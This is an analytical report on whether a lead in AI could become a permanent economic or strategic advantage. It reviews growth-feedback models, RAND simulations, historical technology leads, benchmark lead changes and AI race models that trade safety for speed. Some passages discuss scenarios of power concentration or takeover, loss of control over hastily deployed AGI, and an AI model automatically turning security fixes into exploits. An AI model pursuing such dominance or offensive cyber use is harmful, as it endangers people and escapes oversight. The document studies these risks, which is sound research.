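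They still disagreed about how soon industrial growth would follow progress in AI software. Software might improve very quickly and then level off, while robots and factories took many more years to multiply. Latecomers would then have AI about as good as the leader's before most of the industrial growth happened. Kokotajlo expected the two processes to overlap, and thought the leader might already control more than half of the relevant productive capital by the time rivals caught up in software.

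His own example showed that a short research lead is worth less to a country that lacks the hardware to exploit it. He imagined Israel six months ahead of the United States but with 5 per cent of the world's computing power, while the United States had more than ten times as much. He conceded that the United States would probably catch up fairly quickly.

### From a temporary lead to a permanent one

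Outgrowing the rest of the world would not by itself make a lead permanent. Technology has physical limits, and an economy that reaches them will stop growing. Even if the leader has 90 per cent of world output at that point, the others can keep growing towards the same limits and recover much of their former share.

Davidson therefore adds a step in which the leader, while it is still ahead, claims resources that nobody owns. The largest are in space, since almost all of the sun's energy misses the Earth. A country with 90 per cent of the world's output might claim 90 per cent of the solar system's resources. Even after other countries matched its technology, it would still own most of the energy and materials.

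This step can preserve an existing imbalance even if the resources are divided in proportion to economic size. To widen the imbalance, the leader would need an additional first-mover advantage, such as one that let a country with 60 per cent of world output claim more than 90 per cent of the solar system. Davidson leaves open whether such an advantage exists. The argument also works only if the leader can keep what it claims. Countries that expected to lose almost everything would have a strong reason to intervene before the leader secured its claims.

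Davidson also asks whether one company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, which it might gain by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the available computing power. It would also have to acquire more physical capital than everyone else combined before another company caught up.

The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, far too much for the company to buy. Davidson supposes instead that the company starts with $1 trillion of machines that can make more of themselves and has nine months before it loses its monopoly. If the machines doubled in number every month, they would be worth $512 trillion after nine months. But if they doubled once a year, as he expected after AGI arrives, they would be worth only $1.7 trillion by then, and overtaking the rest of the world would take almost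 nine years even if its capital didn't grow.

Davidson later revised the calculation. The company's deadline comes when its AI software stops improving rapidly, because rivals can then catch up. By that time its AI would be well beyond the first AGI and might have designed machines that multiply much faster. He now considers the scenario more plausible than he first did, though still unlikely. A company would be better than a country at refusing trades that helped its rivals, but it would also need its government to leave it alone while it built enough industry to threaten that government.

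### How economic feedback can widen a lead

Tobias Sytsma's report for RAND, an American research organisation, expresses the economic argument in equations. He defines a *decisive economic advantage* as a regime in which economic feedback makes an initial lead widen by itself, so that the follower cannot restore the balance in time. This can happen even if the leader doesn't intend to dominate others.

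The model compares a leading bloc with a following one. It tracks how good their AI technology is, how widely they use it, and how much computing hardware they have to run it. Each gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the leader's level and the follower's, so a gap of zero means that the two are equal. X is the technology gap and Z is the deployment gap. Once any outside advantage has faded, and provided that both blocs have enough hardware, the gaps change as follows:

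dX/dt = λ_x X + βZ

dZ/dt = ρX + λ_z Z

The parameter λ_x measures how the technology gap affects its own growth, and λ_z does the same for the deployment gap. λ_x is negative if followers tend to catch up in technology. A value of −0.14, for example, halves the technology gap in about five years. The other two parameters link the gaps. Wider use provides experience that improves the technology, at a rate β, and better technology leads to wider use, at a rate ρ.

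Suppose λ_x and λ_z are both negative, so that each gap would close if the other didn't exist. The lead can still widen if:

βρ > λ_x λ_z

A technology gap of X tends to sustain a deployment gap of ρX/|λ_z|. Each year, that deployment gap adds βρX/|λ_z| to the technology gap, while catching up removes |λ_x|X. The technology gap grows if more is added than removed. Sytsma calls this loop, in which the two gaps reinforce each other, a *development flywheel*.

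For example, if λ_x and λ_z are both −0.2, each gap on its own would halve in about three and a half years, and the right-hand side of the condition is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If they are both 0.9, the left-hand side is 0.81 and the leader pulls away.

In practice, a country that wants to use more AI may run out of chips, data centres or electricity. The amount it learns from using AI then depends on its hardware. In the model, the leader's higher income pays for more hardware, which allows wider use, which improves the technology and raises income again. When capital adjusts quickly, this reinvestment loop makes the lead widen if:

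βμ > λ_x (λ_h + μ)

Here μ measures how strongly the income gap increases the hardware gap, and λ_h is negative if hardware gaps tend to close.

Hardware limits can therefore help a follower catch up or keep it behind. In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, the three λ parameters are all −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With unlimited hardware, βρ is 0.08, well above the threshold of 0.0225, so the leader would pull away. With limited hardware, βμ is 0.01, below the threshold of 0.015, so the gap closes. But if the leader turned income into hardware twice as readily, with μ at 0.1, βμ would rise to 0.02 and the threshold would fall to 0.0075, so the leader would pull away despite the shortage.

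If λ_x is positive, the technology gap widens without help from deployment or hardware. This is how the model represents an intelligence explosion. How quickly financial markets supply capital affects how soon the income gap becomes large, but it cannot stop the technology gap from widening in this case.

### What 4,000 simulations found

Nobody has good measurements of most of these parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Each simulation followed the two blocs for 20 years, and the leader began with an outside advantage that lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. Sytsma paid particular attention to cases in which the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's, which requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster.

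| Length of initial advantage | Follower catches up | Hundredfold income gap, fast capital | Hundredfold income gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 62% | 58% |

About a fifth of the simulations converged and about half reached the hundredfold gap. In the rest, the lead was self-widening but had not become extreme after 20 years. The leader's income in these cases was on average only about 30 per cent higher than the follower's, which is far short of world domination.

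A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed the share of simulations that converged. This follows from the equations, in which the feedback parameters determine whether a gap eventually widens or closes, whatever its initial size. The length of the head start mainly affects how large the gap becomes by year 20. The finding therefore doesn't show that a longer head start in the real world would have no effect on whether the gap widens or closes. A leader might use the extra time to buy up a scarce supplier, which could change the parameters.

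Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 per cent had self-reinforcing technology. Another 80 reached it through the reinvestment loop, and only two through the development flywheel alone, because a hardware shortage usually limited wider deployment. In RAND's shorter account of the model, the median time to a hundredfold gap is about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years without one.

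These percentages are shares of the sampled parameter values, not probabilities. Sytsma drew λ_x evenly from the range −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about 62 per cent of draws. Given the other ranges, a positive λ_x always makes the leader pull away. Most of the divergence therefore follows from the range chosen for this one parameter.

About 2,500 of the 4,000 draws probably had self-reinforcing technology, and 1,942 of these, or about 78 per cent, reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, only 82, or about 5 per cent, did. Someone who thought self-reinforcing technology had a 10 per cent chance, and accepted all the other ranges, would put the overall chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13 per cent. If they gave self-reinforcing technology a 30 per cent chance, the overall chance would be about 27 per cent.

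The upper limit for λ_x has a weak basis. Sytsma used estimates that AI software progress doubles effective computing power about every six months, and that automating AI research would make it three to six times as fast. He took a fourfold speed-up and assumed that half of software progress matters for technology as a whole, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a lasting gap after copying. This gives 0.53, which he rounded to 0.5. If only a tenth remained, the limit would be about 0.2, and about 40 per cent of draws would have self-reinforcing technology instead of 62 per cent.

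The calculation also assumes that only the leader automates its research. If a follower did the same a year later, it would speed up too, and part of the difference in feedback that the model treats as lasting would become an ordinary head start.

The figure of 0.53 also doesn't fit the equation. It is a difference between two growth rates, but the model uses it as λ_x, which the equation multiplies by the existing gap. The result equals 0.53 only when the gap is 1 on the logarithmic scale, meaning the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. When the gap is larger, the model makes it grow faster than the estimate justifies.

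At the top of the range, the simulated leads can be absurdly large. If λ_x is 0.5, a leader that begins 65 per cent ahead is ahead after 20 years by a factor with about 4,800 digits, even without any help from deployment. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster as the gap grew, fewer cases would diverge, and the gaps would be very large but finite. The simulations are therefore better evidence about which feedbacks could sustain a lead than about how often a lead would become overwhelming.

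### Acting after the gap has opened

Sytsma also tested two ways a follower could respond if it waited until the leader's income was five times its own. *Full-stack denial* slows the leader's technological progress and restricts the chips and other supplies it needs to expand. *Ecosystem containment* uses measures such as technical standards and procurement bans to keep the leader's AI out of third countries. The table shows how often each response prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20.

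| Response | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 10% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19% |

Denial worked well against leads that depended on reinvestment but did little against an intelligence explosion. When strong denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-reinforcing technology and 6.9 years without it.

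The modelled policies do poorly against an intelligence explosion partly because they are weak. Even strong denial lowers λ_x by only 0.06, while the sampled values go up to 0.50. Unless λ_x was already close to zero, it stayed positive under the policy and the technology gap kept widening. A follower that stole the leader's AI model or sabotaged its data centres might have a much larger effect. The table covers only small restrictions against strong feedback, so it doesn't show that every possible response would fail.

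RAND concludes that a weak response made early does more than a strong one made late. The simulations support acting early most clearly for an intelligence explosion, where strong denial succeeded about a quarter of the time if it began soon enough, but only 12 per cent once the gap was fivefold. When technology didn't reinforce itself, strong denial succeeded three times as often as weak denial even at a fivefold gap, and starting somewhat earlier made little difference to how often strong denial succeeded.

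A government would also have to know what kind of lead it was facing. At first, an intelligence explosion might look much like ordinary commercial success. If the government waited for proof, it could lose its best chance to respond. But if it acted against a lead that was about to shrink anyway, it would give up useful trade and might start the conflict it feared.

The model leaves out two things that could change who wins. It assumes that AGI systems work reliably, with no misuse, alignment failures or loss of control. A bloc that hurried its systems into use might win the economic contest and then be unable to control them. The model also measures only income and leaves out alliances, third countries and war. Sytsma therefore does not claim that a decisive economic advantage must be permanent or lets the leader coerce anyone.

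Nuclear weapons let a country resist a much richer rival. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and roughly a thousand times North Korea's, but the United States cannot dominate either while each can threaten nuclear retaliation. A hundredfold income gap would therefore not be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. The leader would also need technology that could disable its rivals' weapons, or industry too far from Earth for them to threaten. Until then, a nuclear-armed follower could threaten war to stop the leader from claiming the resources that would make its lead permanent.

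## How long have technological leads lasted so far?

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from its first test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union's first test in August 1949. This is the closest modern case to a timing contest over world power, and the United States did not make its lead permanent.

### The nuclear monopoly

The monopoly let the United States destroy Hiroshima and Nagasaki without risking an atomic reply. Japan surrendered within days, although historians disagree about how much the bombs contributed. The monopoly achieved less in peacetime. It didn't stop the Soviet Union from installing communist governments across eastern Europe. When Soviet forces closed the land routes to West Berlin in June 1948, President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but the ones he sent couldn't carry atomic bombs. Supply flights kept the city going for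 nearly eleven months, until the Soviet Union lifted the blockade.

The United States had few atomic bombs with which to threaten other countries: 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, according to declassified government figures. Only a few dozen aircraft could deliver them. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. They expected it to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but not to force a surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. A preventive war would also have needed public support soon after most American soldiers had come home.

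American officials tried to keep control of nuclear weapons without a war. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, worked with Britain to buy up the world's known uranium, and he thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb. But Soviet geologists found enough ore at home and in occupied Europe. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, and said it would give up its own bombs once that control was in place. The Soviet Union would not accept inspections while the Americans still had their weapons.

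The United States also misjudged how long its lead would last. Eight weeks before the Soviet test, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most probable date.

The United States needed years to turn its nuclear knowledge into an arsenal, whereas a leading AI developer can copy a finished model onto as many computers as it controls. If it controls few, it would have a decisive invention but not enough of it, much as the United States did in 1946.

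### Market pioneers

Companies have been first far more often than states, so economists can measure how those companies fared. In *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery identified three main sources of advantage. A pioneer can gain a technological lead through patents or because its costs fall as it gains experience. It can also take scarce assets before anyone else wants them. In nickel mining, for example, the first company in the richest district secured rights to nearly all the high-grade ore and dominated world production for decades. Finally, a pioneer's customers may find it expensive to switch to a competitor.

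Followers have advantages too. They can copy a product for less than it cost to invent, and wait to see which design customers prefer. If the technology changes, they can build for the new version while the pioneer is still tied to its old factories. Lieberman and Montgomery therefore did not claim that being first is generally profitable.

Earlier statistical studies had suggested that entering a market first gives a company an advantage. Many used a database of business units in which pioneers held, on average, just under 30 per cent of their markets. But the database covered only businesses that were still operating, so it left out companies that had opened a market and then gone bankrupt. Managers also decided for themselves whether their business had been "one of the pioneers", and those at a successful latecomer could easily misremember it as one.

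Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis corrected for this in *Pioneer Advantage* (1993). They studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories and used reports written at the time to establish who had sold first. In a typical case, Chux disposable nappies had been on sale for more than 25 years before Pampers, which many people credit with creating the market. The study found that 47 per cent of pioneers failed. Pioneers had an average market share of 10 per cent and were still market leaders in only 11 per cent of categories.

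Golder and Tellis also looked at early leaders, the brands with the largest share while a market was first growing quickly. On average, these entered 13 years after the pioneer and held a 28 per cent share, and only 8 per cent of them failed. Part of that difference comes from the definition, because a brand had to be doing well already to count as an early leader. Still, long head starts gave most pioneers little protection. A head start seems to have lasted when the pioneer used it to secure something that followers could not copy or buy, like the nickel ore.

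### Changes of leader in AI

AI leads have been much shorter than 13 years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, combines scores on more than 50 benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to top the index between then and June 2026. Their median time at the top was about seven weeks, and the longest was 98 days, for OpenAI's o1.

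These figures are for individual models, and a company's new model often overtakes one of its own earlier models. Epoch AI publishes a list of record-setting models with its trend for the index, so leads can be counted by company instead.

| Company with the top model | From | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | April 2024 | 72 |
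| Anthropic | June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 | 200 |
| Google | March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | December 2025 | 180 |

Anthropic took the lead again in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. The lead had then changed hands nine times in 27 months, but OpenAI held it for about 80 per cent of that period. Its rivals repeatedly took the lead and lost it within weeks. The lead therefore looks less contested than the median of seven weeks suggests, although rivals can clearly still challenge it.

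The size of a lead is also hard to judge from released models. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored almost 6 points higher on the index than the best model from any other company. That is about five months of progress at the index's recent rate of 14 points a year. Anthropic's Fable 5 passed it after 47 days, presumably because Fable 5 was already well advanced when OpenAI released its model.

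Some changes of leader may not be real. Fable 5 won by less than one point, well within the uncertainty of the scores, and GPT-5.5 Pro stays narrowly ahead in another edition of the index. Results can also differ between tests. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places on the index in November 2026, but neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee when Epoch's staff tried them on real tasks.

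The economist Brad DeLong went further in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, arguing that if the top model's edge over the pack has shrunk from 26 to 6 per cent, AI is no longer a winner-take-all market. The percentages are a weak basis for this, since Epoch set the index's scale by fixing two models at 130 and 150, and a different choice would change every ratio. Close competition is good evidence that nobody has won yet, but a timing contest, in which the first to reach a threshold wins, can stay close until shortly before it ends.

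### How quickly others catch up

Developers of *open-weight* models publish the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. The delay before such a model matches the best closed one is a rough measure of how quickly AI capabilities spread. Epoch AI estimated that this delay averaged four months between January and late May 2026, compared with about three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

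The estimate depends on what counts as catching up. For each day, Epoch compared the best open-weight model with earlier leading models and found the latest date on which the leader was not significantly better. This test is generous because an open-weight model passes even if it comes out ahead in only 5 per cent of resampled versions of the data. If its central score had to be higher than the leader's, the delay would be six months. Epoch also found an average gap of 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

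*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes a similar comparison on a different index and finds a shorter lag for one model. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. By then, the best closed model scored 60 to GLM-5.2's 51. Matching a particular model takes less time than catching up with the current leader.

The delay also varies by skill. In October 2026, the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. On a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, the delay was about seven months. Models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card have taken up to a year to match the performance of frontier models.

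Epoch gives two reasons why the general estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to published benchmarks. And closed laboratories do not always release their best models.

For some purposes, though, a follower needs only a model that is good enough. Epoch AI also reported that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. A leader six months ahead in cyber capability would still have had to defend against such attacks.

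### Falling prices and rising bills

A lead is also worth less if the same capability soon becomes cheap. In late 2021, GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens (the fragments of text that language models process). By March 2023, a better model cost $2. Across six benchmarks, Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. The price of matching GPT-4's performance on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. The fastest declines were recent when Epoch measured them, so they may not have lasted.

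Better chips explain only a small part of such declines. Chip performance per dollar has risen by about 49 per cent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Most of a 40-fold fall must therefore come from better software, smaller models or thinner profit margins. Followers can copy much of the software, which helps them compete on cost.

But the price of a finished job also depends on how many tokens the model uses. If tokens become 40 times cheaper and a new model uses ten times as many, the job becomes only four times cheaper. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported that Claude Fable 5.1 at its highest setting cost $3.76 per task, 20 per cent more than Fable 5, because it produced about 1.7 times as many tokens. The cost rose despite a price cut for reused input that saved about $1.40 per task.

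Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, argue that benchmarks can give a distorted picture of progress per dollar because much of the recent improvement required more costly models. This is consistent with Epoch's figures, because a customer satisfied with last year's capability pays far less than before, while one who wants the best available may pay more. A leader can earn a great deal from customers who want the best, but only until the next model arrives. Customers satisfied with older capability have many suppliers to choose from, so cost is likely to decide who gets their business.

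### Leads that benchmarks cannot measure

Public rankings cover only the models that developers make available. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, pointed out that outsiders could not independently evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it to the public. Even the public model, Claude Fable 5, was difficult to measure. When Artificial Analysis tested it, the system handed roughly 8 per cent of the tasks to an older model, and the published score combined both models' results.

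A release date also shows when a company chose to sell a model, which may be months after the company began using it. If a company kept its best system for its own research, the gap between public releases could stay at a few weeks while its actual lead grew. Kokotajlo's argument about hoarded discoveries depends on this kind of private lead.

Leads in hardware may last longer than leads in models. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares two sites rather than national totals, but a very large data centre takes about two years to build, so a country that downloads a model four months after the leader may be able to run far fewer copies of it.

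Anthropic's spending on computing has also been growing faster than OpenAI's. It has risen about fourfold a year, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's has risen about threefold. If both rates continued, the ratio of Anthropic's spending to OpenAI's would grow by a third each year and double in about two and a half years. Neither rate can continue for long, but a difference of this size can matter more than which company has the top model in a given month.

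### Is AI-run research breaking the pattern?

All of these leads arose while people did most of the research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude still worked under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The company has not found a sustained doubling of its rate of progress.

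Automating a large share of work can easily produce only a modest gain in speed. Suppose research is a series of equally long steps and AI makes 26 per cent of them instantaneous. The other 74 per cent take as long as before, so the process runs only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to remove half the total time. Real research is less orderly, and AI might also let a laboratory try ideas it would otherwise have skipped, so this example only illustrates how the remaining human work can limit overall speed.

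Epoch AI's index has risen in roughly a straight line since September 2024, with no clear acceleration, and in November 2026 Epoch still put the rate at 14 points a year. Meanwhile, the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If AI systems were already making research much more productive, we would expect the index to rise faster over time unless something else was slowing it. The straight line is imperfect evidence, however, because equal numbers of points need not represent equal advances in the ability to do research.

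The index would also be slow to show a change in pace. If the pace doubled to 28 points a year, the leading model would be only 3.5 points above the old trend after three months, barely more than the uncertainty in recent top scores, which is about 3 points in either direction. New research methods also take time to produce a finished model. The acceleration might continue for half a year before outsiders could be confident of it, which is longer than most models since GPT-4 have stayed at the top.

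The short leads of 2024 to 2026 are good evidence that feedback in AI development has stayed below the critical strength in Sytsma's model, but they cannot show how long a lead would last if feedback exceeded that strength. Similarly, the four years the Soviet Union took to build its own atomic bomb could not have shown what the United States would do with a thousand bombs.

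## Does safety cost time once, or performance for as long as competition lasts?

Even the short leads of 2024 to 2026 could have left time for some safety work. A developer five months ahead of its nearest rival can spend three months on extra tests and still finish first. In a timing contest it loses little, because the prize is about the same whether the winner finishes five months ahead or two. In a performance-and-cost contest, no lead can permanently offset the disadvantage if the safer system costs more to run or does its job less well.

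### Forms of the alignment tax

The *alignment tax* is the extra time, extra money or lost performance involved in making an AI system pursue what its users intend. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes two extremes, no tax, where nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, and the maximum tax, where aligning a system would eliminate all of its performance.

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike distinguished between lost performance, the expense of development, and the time needed to make a newly trained model aligned enough to release. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* similarly sorts contests by how much it helps to be better, cheaper or earlier, and observes that most contests reward all three to some degree. The table adapts these distinctions to the two kinds of contest.

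| Cost of safety | Example | Timing contest | Performance-and-cost contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development delay | Three months of tests before release | Can lose everything if the lead is shorter than the delay | Same effect as starting later |
| One-off expense | A large payment for human feedback on a model's answers | Matters only if it slows the work | A single loss of capital |
| Running cost | A second model that checks every answer | Small if the race ends soon | Slows growth every year |
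| Forbidden uses | A refusal to carry out cyberattacks | Decisive if the winner needs that use to stop its rivals | Loses some customers for as long as the rule lasts |

Developers forbid some uses of a system because of their own values, not because the system is hard to align. Better alignment techniques would not remove the resulting competitive disadvantage.

There is little direct evidence of how much business a firm loses by investing in safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind faster competitors, and that a firm which delays a release to run more tests risks losing market share. Most of the detailed argument comes from mathematical models.

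### A race in which precautions cost speed

The best-known model, from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), is a pure timing contest in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

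μ sets how much capability matters. Complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point, so if μ is 0.5, a careless team beats a completely safe one no matter how capable the safe team is. If μ is 10, capability usually decides the race.

*Enmity*, e, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

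Suppose there are two teams, neither of which knows anyone's capability, even its own. Both choose the same safety level s, so each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the extra chance of winning is worth εse/μ. But in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it ε/2. The team has no reason to change its safety level when the gain equals the loss:

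se/μ = 1/2, which gives s = μ/(2e)

If μ is at least 2e, both teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(2e). When μ and e are both 1, for example, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

The teams behave differently if they know both capabilities. Call the stronger team's lead Δ and its safety level s. The weaker team can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth less than s − Δ to it. Letting the stronger team win is worth s(1 − e). The weaker team therefore gives up if s is no higher than Δ/e, and the stronger team chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. With an enmity of 1, a stronger team with a lead of 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.4. The lead averages only a third of μ, so the stronger team often can't be very safe without giving the weaker team a reason to compete.

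In an intermediate case, each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. It chooses a safety level of c/(1 + e), capped at 1, so less capable teams take more risk. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to two teams.

| Importance of capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Disaster risk if teams know nothing | If each knows its own capability | If both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
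| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Risk falls when capability matters more or the teams are less hostile. More surprisingly, risk is lowest in every row when the teams have no information. A team without information has to choose one safety level for every situation it might be in, whereas an informed team can cut corners when it learns that it is weak or that the race is close.

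More teams usually mean more risk. If μ is 2 and enmity is 1, going from two ignorant teams to five raises the risk from 0 to 60 per cent. If every team knows every capability, the same change raises it from 42 to 67 per cent. More teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With μ at 8 and enmity at 1, the risk is 2.1 per cent with two teams and 1.6 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team is less likely to come first among five teams than between two.

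These results depend on the contest ending as soon as one team wins. Each team chooses its precautions once and cannot respond to its rival, and a tiny difference in score can decide who wins.

### Does knowing about rivals make a race more dangerous?

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes some of these assumptions. In its model, states divide their effort between a technology's performance and its safety. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly changes the chance of victory.

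That helps explain why these authors disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about information. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, summarise the later finding that making capabilities public reduces risk, except in highly rivalrous races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. *Racing to the Precipice* is close to that exception because the team with the highest score always wins. A team gains less by sacrificing safety for a narrow lead if that lead only improves its odds of winning.

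Information can help in two ways. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* explains that a state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability, and one that learns it is far behind may give up the race. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) similarly find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that if rivalry is moderate or the trailing state isn't very capable, that state uses a risky technology only if it catches up.

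People may be less restrained. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which participants who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A game cannot reproduce the stakes of a real disaster, but the result is a reason not to assume that a trailing developer will drop out.

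### When second place has value

Enmity can arise without hatred when the loser receives little, so sharing the winnings can reduce it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the Armstrong model to study this. If the winner of a two-team race keeps two-thirds of the gains and gives the loser a third, the loser gets half as much as the winner, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.5. When μ is 1 and both teams know both capabilities, the risk is then 42 per cent, compared with 67 per cent if the winner keeps everything.

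A market can also leave a share for a latecomer. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, modelled two firms that can each release an AI system immediately or test it for one period and release it later. In their model, a firm that releases a safe system early keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives.

One illustrative case of their model shows how much this share matters. Each system has a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe, the chance that both are safe is 85.5 per cent, and the tests would detect any danger. A safe system earns its firm 1 in a period if it has the market to itself, while an unsafe one costs its firm 10. A firm that releases early and alone therefore expects to lose 0.1 in that period (0.9 − 1.0), but it gains a larger share of the market afterwards.

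If a firm that releases early would keep 55 per cent of the market, both firms wait for the tests. If it would keep 70 per cent, each firm releases early whatever it expects the other to do. At 60 per cent, each firm does what it expects the other to do. A race can therefore happen even when second place is worth 40 per cent of the market, though it is also possible that both firms wait and release safely.

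Choi and colleagues also found that firms can be too slow. When tests are unreliable and the two systems are likely to share faults, each firm may wait for the other to take the risk of finding out.

The size of the early firm's share is uncertain. Choi and colleagues expect user data and switching costs to favour the pioneer. Contributors to Lawfare, a law and national security publication, argue that AI knowledge leaks quickly and that few AI products have network effects strong enough to keep a pioneer dominant. If they are right, a firm that delays briefly for safety loses less than the image of a race suggests.

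Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh move further from the winner-takes-all assumption by letting both firms keep earning from what they have built until a disaster ends all profits. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), only further development creates risk, so a firm can stop and keep its income. The firm weighs the extra profit from continuing against the risk of disaster. If another month of development would raise its future profits by 3 per cent and the risk that month is 2 per cent, it continues. If the risk is 4 per cent, it prefers to stop, provided its rival also stops.

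If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the risk equals the extra profit. If each takes long enough to notice, both may continue until disaster is certain. Somewhat faster detection does not always help, though, because when the firms trust each other only moderately, it can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds safety research that advances at a steady pace. Risk arises only when the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of that research. The firms race when risk is low and slow down when it is high, and in between either outcome can sustain itself. Hidden capabilities make slowing down harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. The claim that ignorance is safest therefore doesn't hold in general once both firms have something to lose.

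The claim that adding competitors increases danger holds up better. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. With enough firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a disaster would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

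In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) shows that slowing research can reduce the risk of catastrophe much more than devoting computing power to safety. In his main scenario, three competing laboratories take 18 months to go from automated coding to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Requiring every laboratory to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety lowers the risk to 53.6 per cent. A common limit on research that stretches the period to 69 months lowers the risk to 4.1 per cent. Gan took the starting figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would choose the assumed pace. His results are therefore not estimates of how fast real laboratories race.

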